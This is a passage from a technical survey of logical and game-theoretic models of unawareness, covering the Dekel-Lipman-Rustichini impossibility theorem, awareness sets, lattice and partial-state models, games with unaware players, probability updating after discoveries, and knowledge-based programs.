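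Holliday objects to the definition on other grounds, using the example of a potential investor who wrongly believes that he knows a firm is profitable. The investor does not know that it is profitable, since it is not, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge. Under the definition, he is therefore unaware of the firm's profitability, although he is thinking about it and is convinced of it. The objection does not affect knowledge in interpreted systems, where negative introspection holds for implicit knowledge, but it matters in models that include false beliefs.

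### The impossibility theorem

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that no choice of possible states can avoid such problems. They consider four properties, each of which should hold for every event E:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). This is one direction of Modica and Rustichini's definition.
- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
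- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware that it is unaware of E.
- **Necessitation:** K(Ω) = Ω. An agent always knows the trivial event, which is true at every state.

Suppose that the agent is unaware of E at some state s.

1. By AU introspection, the agent is also unaware of the event U(E) at s.
2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), the agent does not know at s that it does not know U(E). In symbols, s belongs to ¬K¬K(U(E)).
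3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is Ω.
4. Substituting Ω in step 2 shows that the agent does not know Ω at s.
5. By necessitation, the agent knows Ω at every state, which is a contradiction.

No such state s exists, so U(E) is empty for every E. In the two-state model of Watson, AU introspection fails. Watson never knows that he is unaware of the barking, so the event that he lacks this knowledge is Ω. He knows Ω, so by the definition he is aware of his own unawareness.

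Dekel and colleagues also proved a version without necessitation. It assumes monotonicity, which means that an agent that knows an event also knows every event it entails. Every event entails Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω at step 4 knows nothing. By this result, someone who had never heard of a SIMM would not know their own name. Holliday rejects monotonicity because an agent can know E without having the concepts to consider everything that E entails.

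### Which assumption each way out gives up

Awareness sets avoid the theorem because they apply to formulas, not events. They do not satisfy an assumption that Dekel and colleagues call event sufficiency. Under this assumption, if two formulas are true at exactly the same states, an agent that knows one also knows the other, and an agent that is aware of one is also aware of the other. The formula "i does not know that i is unaware of φ" may be true everywhere, as in step 3, but an agent that lacks the concepts in φ is not aware of this formula and so does not explicitly know it.

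Other researchers keep events and change one of the four properties. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues that an agent with non-trivial unawareness violates necessitation, and replaces it with a revised version. Holliday mentions models by Fukuda in which AU introspection fails.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), by Peter Fritz and Harvey Lederman, distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary state spaces can model at least two of them. According to Holliday, Fritz and Lederman require plausibility and the two introspection properties only at a designated set of states. The proof then fails at step 3, because K(U(E)) contains no designated state but may contain other states, so its complement need not be Ω. In their models, each state has an equivalence relation on all states, and the agent is aware of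 E at a state if any two states related by that state's relation are either both in E or both outside it.

Holliday gives up the second half of plausibility, U(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(E). He points out that it causes trouble even without the two introspection properties. Let F be the event that E is true and the agent is aware of E but does not know E. The agent cannot know F, since that would involve knowing E, which F rules out. "The agent does not know F" is therefore the trivial event Ω, which the agent knows. Plausibility then implies that the agent cannot be unaware of F, however obscure E is. The argument is persuasive for events, because an agent can know Ω without thinking of it as "I do not know F". It would fail for formulas, since anyone who considers the formula "I do not know F" must have the concepts in F.

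### A lattice of state spaces

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2006) replaces the single state space with several, one for each vocabulary. The spaces form a lattice, ordered from poorer to richer vocabularies, and projections map each state to its description in a poorer vocabulary. Halpern and Rêgo give a version in which a vocabulary is a set of primitive propositions.

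Suppose that p means "the server is up" and q means "its certificate is valid". The lattice has four spaces with nine states in total:

- S_pq contains (p, q), (p, ¬q), (¬p, q) and (¬p, ¬q).
- S_p contains (p) and (¬p).
- S_q contains (q) and (¬q).
- S_∅ contains a single state, that describes nothing.

The projection from S_pq to S_p deletes the information about q, so it maps both (p, q) and (p, ¬q) to (p).

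An event B↑ consists of a set B of states in one space and all the states in richer spaces that project into B. The event p is {(p)}↑, which contains (p), (p, q) and (p, ¬q). Its negation starts from the other states of the same space, so ¬p is {(¬p)}↑ and contains (¬p), (¬p, q) and (¬p, ¬q). States where p is undefined, such as (q) and (¬q), belong to neither event.

The event "p or not p" is S_p↑, the six states where p is defined. Its negation contains no states, but negating it again should give S_p↑ and not, say, S_q↑. Heifetz and colleagues therefore introduce a separate empty event for each space. Halpern and Rêgo achieve the same effect by representing an event as a pair of sets, the states where it is true and the states where it is false. The empty event for S_p is then the pair (∅, S_p↑).

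Conjunction is intersection, and "E or F" means "not both ¬E and ¬F", so "p or q" is defined only in S_pq. It is undefined at (p), even though p is true there.

The example also has two agents. Mia, a technician, has never heard of certificates and cannot tell whether the server is up. Leo, a security engineer, always knows everything the current vocabulary can describe.

| Space of the current state | States Mia considers possible | States Leo considers possible |
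|---|---|---|
| S_pq | (p) and (¬p) | the current state |
| S_p | (p) and (¬p) | the current state |
| S_q | | the current state |
| S_∅ | | the current state |

The model satisfies the conditions that Heifetz and colleagues impose. All the states an agent considers possible lie in one space, whose vocabulary is no richer than that of the current state. The current state is one of these states or projects to one of them, and the agent considers the same states possible at each of them. Two further conditions keep the agent's knowledge and ignorance consistent when a state is projected to a poorer vocabulary.

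Suppose the current state is (p, q). Mia does not know p, since she considers (¬p) possible. "Mia does not know p" is true at both states she considers, so she knows that she does not know p. She is aware of p but uncertain about it. At those two states q is undefined, and so is "Mia does not know q". She therefore knows neither q nor that she does not know q, so she is unaware of q. Leo knows p and q, and he knows that Mia is unaware of q. Mia knows that Leo knows whether the server is up, but she cannot consider whether he knows anything about the certificate.

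The impossibility argument fails here because Ω is no longer the only event that is true wherever it is defined. "Mia is unaware of q" is the event S_q↑, which contains the six states where q is defined. She never knows this event, so in step 3 "Mia does not know that she is unaware of q" is also S_q↑, not the set of all nine states. Step 4 then shows only that she does not know S_q↑. She still knows the set of all nine states, so necessitation holds.

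Holliday classifies this as giving up KU introspection, because K(U(E)) is now an empty event attached to a particular space rather than the single event ∅. He reports the reply that the model preserves the spirit of the property, but answers that the change also has a conceptual drawback, because the events no longer form a Boolean algebra. For instance, p should entail "p or q", but the state (p) belongs to the event p and not to the event "p or q".

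### Equivalence with awareness sets

Halpern and Rêgo prove that modelling awareness with a lattice of spaces is equivalent, under certain conditions, to modelling it with a list of formulas. They call an awareness structure propositionally determined if primitive propositions generate awareness and each agent has the same awareness set at all the states it considers possible. An interpreted system meets both conditions if each agent's local state determines its vocabulary and the vocabulary generates its awareness set.

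For a formula φ built from primitive propositions with ¬, ∧ and the operators K_i, let φ_X be the result of replacing every K_i with X_i. Assume that the agents' possibility relations satisfy the S5 conditions, or their counterparts in the lattice. Halpern and Rêgo's theorem has two directions:

- For every lattice model there is a propositionally determined awareness structure with the same states, such that φ is true at a state in the lattice model exactly when φ_X is true there in the awareness structure. This applies at every state where φ is defined.
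- For every propositionally determined awareness structure there is a lattice model that agrees with it in the same way. Its states are pairs (s, Ψ), one for each original state s and each vocabulary Ψ, and φ is true at (s, Ψ) exactly when φ_X is true at s, provided that Ψ contains all of φ's propositions.

The second construction can produce more states than necessary. With four original states and two propositions, it produces 16 pairs, but the lattice for Mia and Leo needs only nine states.

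It follows that φ is never false in any such lattice model exactly when φ_X is valid in propositionally determined awareness structures. The result is stated in terms of "never false" because no interesting formula in this language is true at every state of every lattice model, and even p ∨ ¬p is undefined at states whose vocabulary lacks p.

Modica and Rustichini's definition is also correct in these awareness structures. Suppose agent i is aware of φ but does not explicitly know it. Then i does not implicitly know φ either, and by negative introspection it implicitly knows that it does not. Its vocabulary covers the formula ¬X_i φ, so it explicitly knows ¬X_i φ. Conversely, an agent that explicitly knows either φ or ¬X_i φ must have φ's vocabulary. The proof requires negative introspection for implicit knowledge, which Holliday's overconfident investor lacks.

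### Partial states

Holliday models awareness in a single space of partial possibilities, ordered by how specific they are. In his version of the Watson story, the possibility m leaves open whether the dog barked. Its two refinements are b, in which the dog barked, and n, in which it did not. Each possibility also specifies which possibilities Watson can entertain. In b he can entertain all three, but in n he can entertain only m.

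Roughly, an agent is aware of E if it can distinguish E from ¬E starting from any possibility it can entertain. If it can entertain a possibility v, it must also be able to entertain the least specific refinements of v that settle E and those that settle ¬E. In n, Watson can entertain m but not b or n, which would settle whether the dog barked. He is therefore unaware both of the dog's barking and of its not barking, so symmetry holds. He is also unaware of his own unawareness.

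In this model, ¬E contains the possibilities that have no refinement in E. The possibility m belongs neither to "the dog barked" nor to its negation, but it belongs to their disjunction because each way of refining m settles whether the dog barked. The disjunction is therefore Ω, which every agent is aware of, and the events form a Boolean algebra.

Watson never knows that he is unaware of the barking, so the event that he does not know this is again Ω. He knows Ω, which violates plausibility. Holliday compares the reasoning behind plausibility here to inferring that a student who is aware of a number n must be aware of every number from which n can be calculated. Holliday keeps the second half of plausibility only for events E where ¬K(E) is not Ω. With this restriction, the model satisfies all the properties in the 1998 theorem and still contains unawareness.

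Holliday can also represent the overconfident investor, who is aware of profitability but unaware of the sophisticated fraud that conceals the firm's losses. This is possible because awareness in the model does not depend on knowledge or belief. Holliday gives two models in which an agent knows and believes only Ω, but in one it is aware of every event and in the other it is unaware of whether the dog barked. Awareness in these models therefore cannot be defined in terms of knowledge and belief.

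### Knowing that one is unaware of something

In these models, Mia cannot know that she is unaware of q. But she may well know that Leo is aware of something she is not, just as a family doctor refers a patient to an oncologist for a treatment she cannot name herself. Halpern and Rêgo express this as X_1 ∃x(A_2 x ∧ ¬A_1 x), where agent 1 is Mia and agent 2 is Leo.

The variable x has to range over formulas. Logicians normally let such variables range over sets of states, but two formulas can be true at the same states even if only one of them is in an agent's awareness set. Halpern and Rêgo restrict x to formulas without quantifiers, because otherwise the truth of ∀x x would depend on the truth of every formula, including ∀x x itself.

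It matters whether the quantifier is inside or outside the knowledge operator. In one of their examples, a broker is aware that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings, and his client is not. The client explicitly knows that there is some formula that the broker is aware of and he is not. The broker knows which formula it is, so ∃x X_2(A_2 x ∧ ¬A_1 x) is true, with the broker as agent 2. With the added expressive power, no program can decide whether an arbitrary formula of this logic is valid, although a program can list all the valid formulas.

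If awareness is propositionally determined, the logic has the further defect that an agent can never be uncertain whether it is aware of everything. Every state uses the same language, and an agent has the same awareness set at every state it considers possible. So the formula ∀x A_i x, "i is aware of everything", is either true at all of those states or false at all of them. Agent i is always aware of this formula, because it contains no primitive propositions, and therefore always knows whether it is true.

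In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, Halpern and Rêgo (2009) repair this by giving each state its own language. The quantifiers at a state range only over formulas in that state's language. Suppose that agent i is aware only of p and considers states s and t possible. The language of s contains only p, and the language of t contains p and q. Then ∀x A_i x is true at s and false at t, so the agent does not know whether it is aware of everything. The proposition q stands for a concept the agent may lack, and the agent need not understand q.

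The repair invalidates the Barcan axiom, a standard law for quantifiers. At s, for each formula in the language, the agent knows that it is aware of that formula, but it does not know that it is aware of all formulas. Without quantifiers, and if the possibility relations are equivalence relations, K_i obeys exactly the axioms of Heifetz and colleagues' lattice models. Awareness of φ then amounts to K_i(φ ∨ ¬φ), which is true if φ belongs to the language of every state that i considers possible.

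### What each kind of model can express

| Situation | Awareness sets | Lattice of spaces | Partial states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of one formula but not of another with the same truth conditions | yes | only if their vocabularies differ | no, since awareness applies to events |
| Aware of "E and F" but not of F | yes, for arbitrary sets | no | yes |
| Aware of E and overconfident about it | yes, with a belief relation | no | yes |
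| Knows that there is something of which it is unaware | yes, with quantifiers | no | only if one adds a quantified language |

The second row makes sense once one distinguishes events from sentences. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, which is a more general notion, so "Nash" and "Nash and correlated" are the same event. A student who knows only the simpler concept is aware of that event, but not of the event that the players are in a correlated equilibrium. She would not understand a sentence containing the word "correlated", including "Nash and correlated".

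State-based models can be compact. Holliday uses 37 partial possibilities, which generate 2^20 events, to model a game in which one player does not realise that her opponent has a third move. Awareness sets are still needed if awareness means being able to compute an answer, because two formulas with the same vocabulary and truth conditions can differ greatly in difficulty.

A language with awareness sets can also express differences that the agent cannot notice. *Knowledge, awareness, and bisimulation* (van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues, 2013) describes two models of an agent that considers only state t possible at s, and only state u possible at t. The agent is aware of p at s but not at t or u, and p is true at s and t. The models differ only in whether p is true at u. They should be the same from the agent's perspective, but X_i K_i p is true at s in one and false at s in the other.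 If the language contains explicit knowledge and awareness but not implicit knowledge (K_i), no formula distinguishes the two models at s. A modeller who wants to describe only what the agent can notice should therefore leave K_i out of the language.

Partial awareness, in which an agent has a concept but is unaware of some of the properties that define it, also depends on language. In an example from Halpern and Piermont, a buyer wants a computer only if it has property Q, which she is unaware of. She has heard of quantum computers but is unsure what defines one. She considers three states possible.

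| State | Properties of the computer | Definition of "quantum computer" | Is it a quantum computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q | P and Q | yes |
| 2 | P only | P and Q | no |
| 3 | neither | none of P, Q and a third property, R | yes |

The buyer cannot write a contract that mentions Q, and a contract for "a quantum computer" would oblige her to buy in state 3. But she is aware of P, and a contract for "a quantum computer with property P" leads to a sale only in state 1, the only state where the computer has Q. Halpern and Piermont argue that a purely state-based model cannot express such a contract. The buyer's concept is a piece of language whose definition can vary between states, and she can use it without being able to state that definition.

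## Memory when awareness changes

An agent with perfect recall never loses implicit knowledge of a stable fact. It can still lose explicit knowledge of that fact while its memory stays intact, because explicit knowledge also requires awareness. Kubono and Tojo's cookbook reader, for example, stopped explicitly knowing the colour of her phone without forgetting it. For an agent whose awareness can change, "remembering everything" therefore means keeping both its information and its awareness.

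### When explicit knowledge persists

Agent i has monotone awareness if its awareness set never loses a formula during a run, that is, if 𝒜_i(r_i(m)) ⊆ 𝒜_i(r_i(n)) whenever m ≤ n. Suppose that i has perfect recall and monotone awareness, that φ is stable, and that X_i φ is true at (r, m).

1. By the definition of explicit knowledge, K_i φ and A_i φ are both true at (r, m).
2. K_i φ stays true, because i has perfect recall and φ is stable.
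3. A_i φ stays true, because i has monotone awareness.
4. X_i φ is therefore true at every later time in r.

So X_i φ is itself stable. If agent j also has perfect recall and monotone awareness, then X_j X_i φ is stable by the same argument, and so on for any depth of nesting.

The argument needs all three conditions, and each row of the table drops exactly one of them. In the lamp example, the lamp flashes once, at time 1 or time 2, and the agent sees only whether it is lit. The table uses the run in which the lamp flashes at time 1.

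| Condition dropped | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | Its local state is the time and the latest observation. It is always aware of "early". | It explicitly knows "early" at time 2. At time 3 it can no longer tell the two runs apart. |
| Monotone awareness | It has synchronous perfect recall, but is aware of "early" only up to time 2. | From time 3 it knows "early" only implicitly. |
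| Stability | It has synchronous perfect recall and is always aware of "the lamp is lit". | It explicitly knows at time 1 that the lamp is lit. At time 2 this is false. |

Perfect recall lets a modeller make awareness monotone, though it does not imply monotonicity. The agent's local state determines all its earlier local states, so the modeller can add the contents of every earlier awareness set to the current one. "Aware of φ" then means "has considered φ at some time". Without perfect recall this may be impossible, because an agent may reach the same local state by two histories and have considered φ in only one of them.

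### Explicit knowledge without new evidence

An agent can also gain explicit knowledge without learning anything about the world. Suppose the agent watching the lamp has synchronous perfect recall but has never thought about when the flash came. At time 5, in both runs, somebody asks whether the flash was early, and the question adds "early" to the agent's awareness set. In the early run, the agent's observations have settled the answer since time 1. It now knows the answer explicitly, although it considers the same run possible as before. Because the question comes in both runs, it gives the agent no evidence about which run it is in. A question that comes only in some runs can help the agent rule out the others, so it may supply evidence as well as a concept.

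van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Inference, Promotion, and the Dynamics of Awareness*, treat such changes as operations on a model. Considering φ adds φ to the agent's awareness set at every world and leaves the worlds and the relation between them alone. Neglecting φ removes it again. Let [+φ]ψ mean that ψ is true after the agent considers φ, and [−φ]ψ that ψ is true after the agent neglects φ. Two laws hold:

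- K φ ⇒ [+φ] X φ,
- X φ ⇒ [−φ] K φ.

The first law holds because considering φ can change the truth value only of formulas that contain A φ. Since φ is too short to contain A φ, it remains true wherever it was true before. A public announcement of φ that people consciously take in removes the worlds where φ is false and makes the audience consider φ. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues allow changes in awareness to differ between agents by specifying, for each event, which propositions each agent becomes aware or unaware of.

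Considering φ can destroy explicit knowledge of other formulas. If awareness sets are arbitrary, an agent may explicitly know "I am not aware of φ", which becomes false as soon as the agent considers φ. In earlier work, van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada stored explicit knowledge as a separate set of formulas and found that they could safely carry over only purely factual formulas from one moment to the next.

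The law K φ ⇒ [+φ] X φ suits an agent that lacked a concept or was not paying attention. They concede that it does not suit an agent that, like the monitoring program, has yet to work out the answer.

### Games in which players discover moves

An agent cannot choose a move it has never thought of, or plan for another agent to choose it. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) studies the consequences in extensive games, which represent play as a tree. A history is a sequence of moves from the root, and an information set groups the histories that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Halpern and Rêgo interpret an information set as the set of histories at which the player has the same local state, which may include histories the player cannot consider possible. If Bob has never thought of defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, his information set after Alice's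 hidden move still includes the history in which she defects.

An augmented game adds an awareness level, A_i(h), for each history h at which player i moves. This is the set of histories of the underlying game that i is aware of at h. Halpern and Rêgo impose several conditions, including:

- **Perfect recall:** players remember their own actions and the information sets they have passed through.
- **Dependence on information:** if h and h′ are in the same information set of player i, then A_i(h) = A_i(h′). In an interpreted system, the counterpart is that the local state determines the awareness set.
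- **No forgetting of histories:** if i moves at h and again at a later history h′, then A_i(h) ⊆ A_i(h′). This is monotone awareness.

Players with different awareness see different games, so the model needs more than one augmented game. The modeller's game contains every move and describes how awareness actually changes. For each history, the model also specifies which augmented game the player about to move believes is the real one. This subjective game contains exactly the histories of the underlying game that the player is aware of, and no player in it is aware of any other histories.

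In Halpern and Rêgo's example, player A moves first. If she goes down, the game ends and both players get 1. If she goes across, player B chooses between going down, which gives 2 to A and 3 to B, and going across, which gives 0 to A and 2 to B. In one Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game, A goes across and B goes down. But if A does not realise that B can go down, she expects 0 from going across and 1 from going down, so she goes down.

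Now suppose that both players are aware of every move, but A believes with probability p that B is unaware of his move down. There are three games to consider:

- **The modeller's game** is the original tree. B takes this to be the real game.
- **A's subjective game** starts with a chance move that makes B unaware with probability p and aware otherwise.
- **The unaware B's game** contains no move down for B. In it, A is unaware of that move too.

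In an ordinary game, a strategy is a plan for every situation that could arise. No player can make such a plan for moves she has yet to discover. Halpern and Rêgo therefore assign a separate local strategy to each pair of a player and a game which that player might take to be real. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each local strategy is a best response, within its own game, to the other local strategies. The example has these equilibria:

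| Local strategy | p < 1/2 | p > 1/2 | Any p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in her own subjective game | across | down | down |
| A as the unaware B imagines her | down | down | down |
| B when aware of down | down | down | across |
| B when unaware of down | across | across | across |
| Actual payoffs (A, B) | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If an aware B would go down, A expects 2(1 − p) from going across, which exceeds the 1 she gets from going down only if p < 1/2. When p > 1/2, A's doubt about B's awareness is enough to make both players miss the better outcome, even though neither is unaware of anything.

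Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game with awareness has a generalised Nash equilibrium. They combine all the subjective games into one standard game, in which a chance move selects one of them. Each pair of a player and a game becomes a separate player, who gets a payoff of 0 if chance selects a different game. The Nash equilibria of this standard game correspond exactly to the generalised equilibria of the original.

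The equilibrium in the last column depends on an aware B planning to go across, although he would gain by going down if he got to move. One defence of such plans is that a player could write a program to play for him and then leave. In *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Rêgo and Halpern (2007) point out that this defence fails when awareness can grow, because a player who discovers new moves has to rewrite the program. They define a generalised sequential equilibrium, which requires a best response even at information sets that play never reaches, so an aware B has to go down. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

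A player may also suspect that her opponent has a move she cannot name. Halpern and Rêgo represent this suspicion with a virtual move in her subjective game, followed by her estimate of the payoffs. They compare this to how a chess program searches to a certain depth and then evaluates the position.

### Kuhn's theorem with unawareness

In game theory, perfect recall also determines how players can randomise. A player using a mixed strategy draws a complete plan at random before the game, while a player using a behaviour strategy randomises independently at each information set. Suppose a player moves twice and tosses a coin before the game to choose between the plans "left, then left" and "right, then right". If she remembers her first move, she can produce the same result with a behaviour strategy by tossing a coin at the first move and repeating that choice at the second. If she forgets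 it, independent coin tosses at the two moves will sometimes produce "left, then right".

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that an ordinary game, with at least two actions at every decision, has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if they reach each node with the same probability, whatever the other players do. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) extends the result to games with several trees. The richest tree contains all physical moves, and the others leave some out. A player's information set at a node may lie in a poorer tree, and it then represents both what she cannot distinguish and what she is unaware of.

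Their definition of perfect recall compares nodes in different trees. Suppose player i took action a at node n_1 on the way to node n. Then every node in her information set at n must come after a node where she had the same information set as at n_1 and took action a. As in an interpreted system, her past must be the same in all situations she cannot distinguish.

In this framework, a player's awareness cannot shrink along a path if the player's information set never lies in a tree richer than the one containing the current node. Suppose that i's information set lies in tree T at n_1 and in tree T′ at a later node n. By perfect recall, some earlier node in T′ has the same information set as n_1. That information set lies in T, so T cannot be richer than T′. Monotone awareness is a separate assumption in interpreted systems and augmented games, but here it follows from perfect recall because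 the information set records awareness.

Strategies also need a new interpretation, because a player who is unaware of some actions cannot choose from the set of all complete plans. Foo and Schipper treat a strategy as a list of what the player would do if she considered a given set of nodes possible. A mixed or behaviour strategy is then a conjecture about her play and need not be something she chooses. Other players can form beliefs only about the part of her strategy that concerns trees they can conceive of. No strategy can select an action the player is unaware of at the time.

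Foo and Schipper prove that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy of hers has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Let σ_i be the mixed strategy, h the player's information set at node n, S_i(n) the set of her plans that allow play to reach n, and S_i(n, a) the set of those that then choose a. The behaviour strategy chooses a at h with probability

β_i(h)(a) = σ_i(S_i(n, a)) / σ_i(S_i(n)).

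If the denominator is 0, any probabilities will do. Perfect recall ensures that the same plans allow play to reach n and every node in h, so the ratio is the same at all these nodes. The probability of a whole path is the product of these ratios. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the probability that σ_i assigns to plans consistent with the path.

The theorem also requires nondelusion, which means that a player's information set always contains a copy of the node she is actually at. Foo and Schipper show why with a game in which player 1 can go left, middle or right, and player 2 is unaware of "right". After "middle", player 2 chooses a or b, and after b he chooses again, between a′ and b′. After "right", he immediately chooses between a′ and b′. In that case, he concludes that player 1 went to the middle and that he himself chose b, because he has no concept of "right".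 The game still satisfies the definition of perfect recall because he hasn't forgotten any action, even though he believes he took one that he didn't.

Suppose player 2 tosses a coin between the plans (a, a′) and (b, b′). After "middle", player 2 sometimes plays b but never follows it with a′, so an equivalent behaviour strategy must give a′ probability 0. But after "right", the mixed strategy chooses a′ half the time. No behaviour strategy can do both, because player 2 has the same information set in the two situations.

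The converse of Kuhn's theorem fails even with nondelusion. In another of Foo and Schipper's examples, a player is at first aware only of actions L and R. If she took M or m, she would become aware of both but would not know which she had taken, so the game violates perfect recall. Yet every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, because she cannot choose M or m while unaware of them. Foo and Schipper recover the converse only by requiring each player's awareness to stay constant along every path. The rule that players choose only actions they are aware of also excludes slips, such as a pilot pressing the wrong button in a dogfight and never realising it.

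### Updating probabilities after a discovery

When an agent learns that an event has happened, it can update its probabilities by conditioning on that event. Becoming aware of a proposition is different, because the agent does not learn whether the proposition is true. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case called reverse Bayesianism. Roughly, when an agent becomes aware of a new proposition, the relative likelihood of any two propositions it was already aware of should not change.

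In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) object that a discovery can itself be informative. Suppose agent i is fairly sure he is aware of everything relevant. He sees agent j behave strangely and concludes that j is probably irrational. If i then discovers a fact he had never considered, he has reason to think j may have had good grounds for behaving that way.

Their model adds probabilities to Halpern and Rêgo's logic in which each state has its own language. They use the name "shadow propositions" for those that stand for concepts the agent may lack. When the agent becomes aware of new propositions, it updates in three steps:

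1. It discards every state with too few shadow propositions to account for the discovery.
2. It conditions on the remaining states.
3. In each remaining state, it replaces shadow propositions with the new ones. If there are several ways to do so, it may split the state and divide its probability among the resulting versions.

For instance, suppose that i initially assigns these probabilities:

| State | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
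|---|---|---|
| i lacks no concept, and j is irrational | 0.7 | 0 |
| i lacks one concept, and j is irrational | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| i lacks one concept, and j is rational | 0.2 | 2/3 |

The probability that j is rational rises from 0.2 to 2/3, whereas reverse Bayesianism would leave it unchanged. Unlike the question about the lamp, this discovery rules out a possibility, because i learns that he lacked a concept. If i had assigned probability 0 to lacking a concept, Halpern and Piermont's rule would not constrain his new beliefs, just as ordinary conditioning is undefined for an event of probability 0.

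*Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (Grant and Quiggin, 2009) suggests why an agent might take seriously the possibility that it lacks a concept. The agent has made discoveries before and can see that others have limited awareness, and both observations are inductive evidence that it is still unaware of something.

Halpern and Piermont apply their rule to restaurants that decide whether to display a hygiene rating. If customers know the rating system, the best restaurants display their ratings, so customers assume that any restaurant that doesn't is not among the best. The next-best restaurants then gain by displaying theirs, and the same reasoning applies down to the lowest rating. A customer who has never heard of the ratings draws no conclusion when a restaurant doesn't display one.

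Suppose that restaurants have quality 1, 2 or 3, which is also what a meal there is worth to a customer. An unaware customer assigns these qualities probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so he will pay up to 7/4. If a restaurant of quality 2 displays its rating, a customer who interprets it correctly will pay up to 2. But a customer who thinks the rating covers both of the lower qualities will assign them probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and pay only up to 4/3. The restaurant should therefore display its rating only if it is confident enough that customers will understand it. If it has to post one price in advance and wants to maximise expected revenue, it can display the rating, charge 2 and sell only to customers who interpret the rating correctly. This earns more than the 7/4 it would get without displaying the rating only if the probability of a correct interpretation is above 7/8.

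## Programs with tests for knowledge

In the bit-transmission problem, S may stop sending only when it knows that R has the bit. A designer can write that condition into the program itself and leave open how S finds out. A knowledge-based program is one whose conditions may test what an agent knows. Fagin and colleagues give each agent i a list of clauses of the form

if t ∧ k do a,

where t is an ordinary test on i's local state, k is a Boolean combination of formulas K_i φ, and a is an action. In every round the agent picks a clause whose tests are true, and does nothing if there is none. A standard program has no knowledge tests.

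Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs*, write the two agents of the bit-transmission problem in essentially this form:

- **S:** if ¬K_S K_R(bit) do sendbit
- **R:** if K_R(bit) ∧ ¬K_R K_S K_R(bit) do sendack

S's program does not mention acks, so it also works on lines where S can learn in some other way that R has the bit. Halpern and Moses consider a line on which every message takes exactly five rounds. A standard sender that waits for an ack sends the bit ten times, while a sender that has a clock and tests for knowledge sends it five times, because after five rounds it knows that the first copy has arrived.

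### What counts as an implementation

No machine can run these programs as they stand. Whether K_S K_R(bit) is true depends on which runs the system contains. The runs depend on what the agents do, and what they do depends on whether K_S K_R(bit) is true. De Haan, Hesselink and Renardel de Lavalette, in *Knowledge-Based Asynchronous Programming*, call this a vicious circle. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) replies that the definition only appears circular. Although one cannot compute the runs directly from the program, one can take any protocol P and check whether it fits:

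1. Generate the interpreted system I(P) that represents P.
2. Evaluate the program's knowledge tests in I(P). This gives the actions that the program prescribes in each local state.
3. P implements the program if these are the actions that P itself prescribes.

A protocol P implements a program Pg when P = Pg^{I(P)}, where I(P) is the system that P generates and Pg^I is the protocol that results from evaluating Pg's tests in a system I. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden state the condition in terms of programs. They replace every knowledge test with a concrete test on the agent's local state, and the resulting program implements Pg if, in the system it generates, each concrete test is true exactly where the knowledge test it replaced is true.

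For S, the concrete test is "no ack has arrived", and for R it is "the bit has arrived". The resulting program is the original bit-transmission procedure. It implements the program with knowledge tests because the concrete tests agree with the knowledge tests in the system it generates. The second half of R's knowledge test is always true in that system, since R never knows that an ack has arrived.

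The designer still ascribes this knowledge from outside, and S only checks for an ack. *Epistemic Logic and Explicit Knowledge in Distributed Programming* (Witzel and Zvesper, 2008) instead proposes giving processes explicit access to their knowledge, for algorithms that have to reason about it.

### Programs with no implementation or with two

The equation P = Pg^{I(P)} need not have a solution. Van der Meyden, in *Knowledge-Based Programs*, a set of lecture slides, gives this example:

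if K_1(¬◇(bit = 1)) do bit := 1.

A bit starts at 0, agent 1 sees only the bit, and only agent 1 can change it. Under the program, the agent sets the bit to 1 if it knows that the bit will never be 1, and otherwise does nothing. No protocol implements this program. If a protocol leaves the bit alone, the agent knows that the bit will never be 1, so the program requires it to set the bit. If a protocol sets the bit, the test is false, so the program requires the agent to do nothing. A protocol that permits both actions also fails, because the bit becomes 1 in some runs, so the test is again false and the program permits only doing nothing.

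Without the negation, the program has two implementations:

if K_1(◇(bit = 1)) do bit := 1.

If the agent sets the bit, it knows from the start that the bit will be 1, so the test is true and setting the bit is correct. If it never sets the bit, the test is false and doing nothing is correct. The program gives no reason to prefer either behavior.

### Conditions for exactly one implementation

Both one-line programs test for a fact about the future, which depends on the action that the test is supposed to select. Van der Meyden's slides state a theorem that excludes such cases. A knowledge-based program has exactly one system that represents it if three conditions hold:

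- Its tests contain no temporal operators.
- Every finite execution that the protocol and the environment allow is the beginning of some admissible run. The condition Fair meets this requirement, because deliveries can follow any finite series of losses.
- The context provides witnesses. Whenever K_i φ is false at time m, φ is false at some point that agent i cannot distinguish from the present one and whose time is at most m.

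Every synchronous system provides witnesses, because at time m an agent that knows the time considers only points at time m possible. To see why the theorem holds, suppose that two systems represent the program. They start with the same initial states. If they agree up to time m, they contain the same witnesses up to time m, so every test has the same result in both. The agents therefore have the same actions available in the next round, and the systems agree up to time m + 1. A system that represents the program can be built round by round in the same way. Implementations can then differ only in what they do at local states that never arise.

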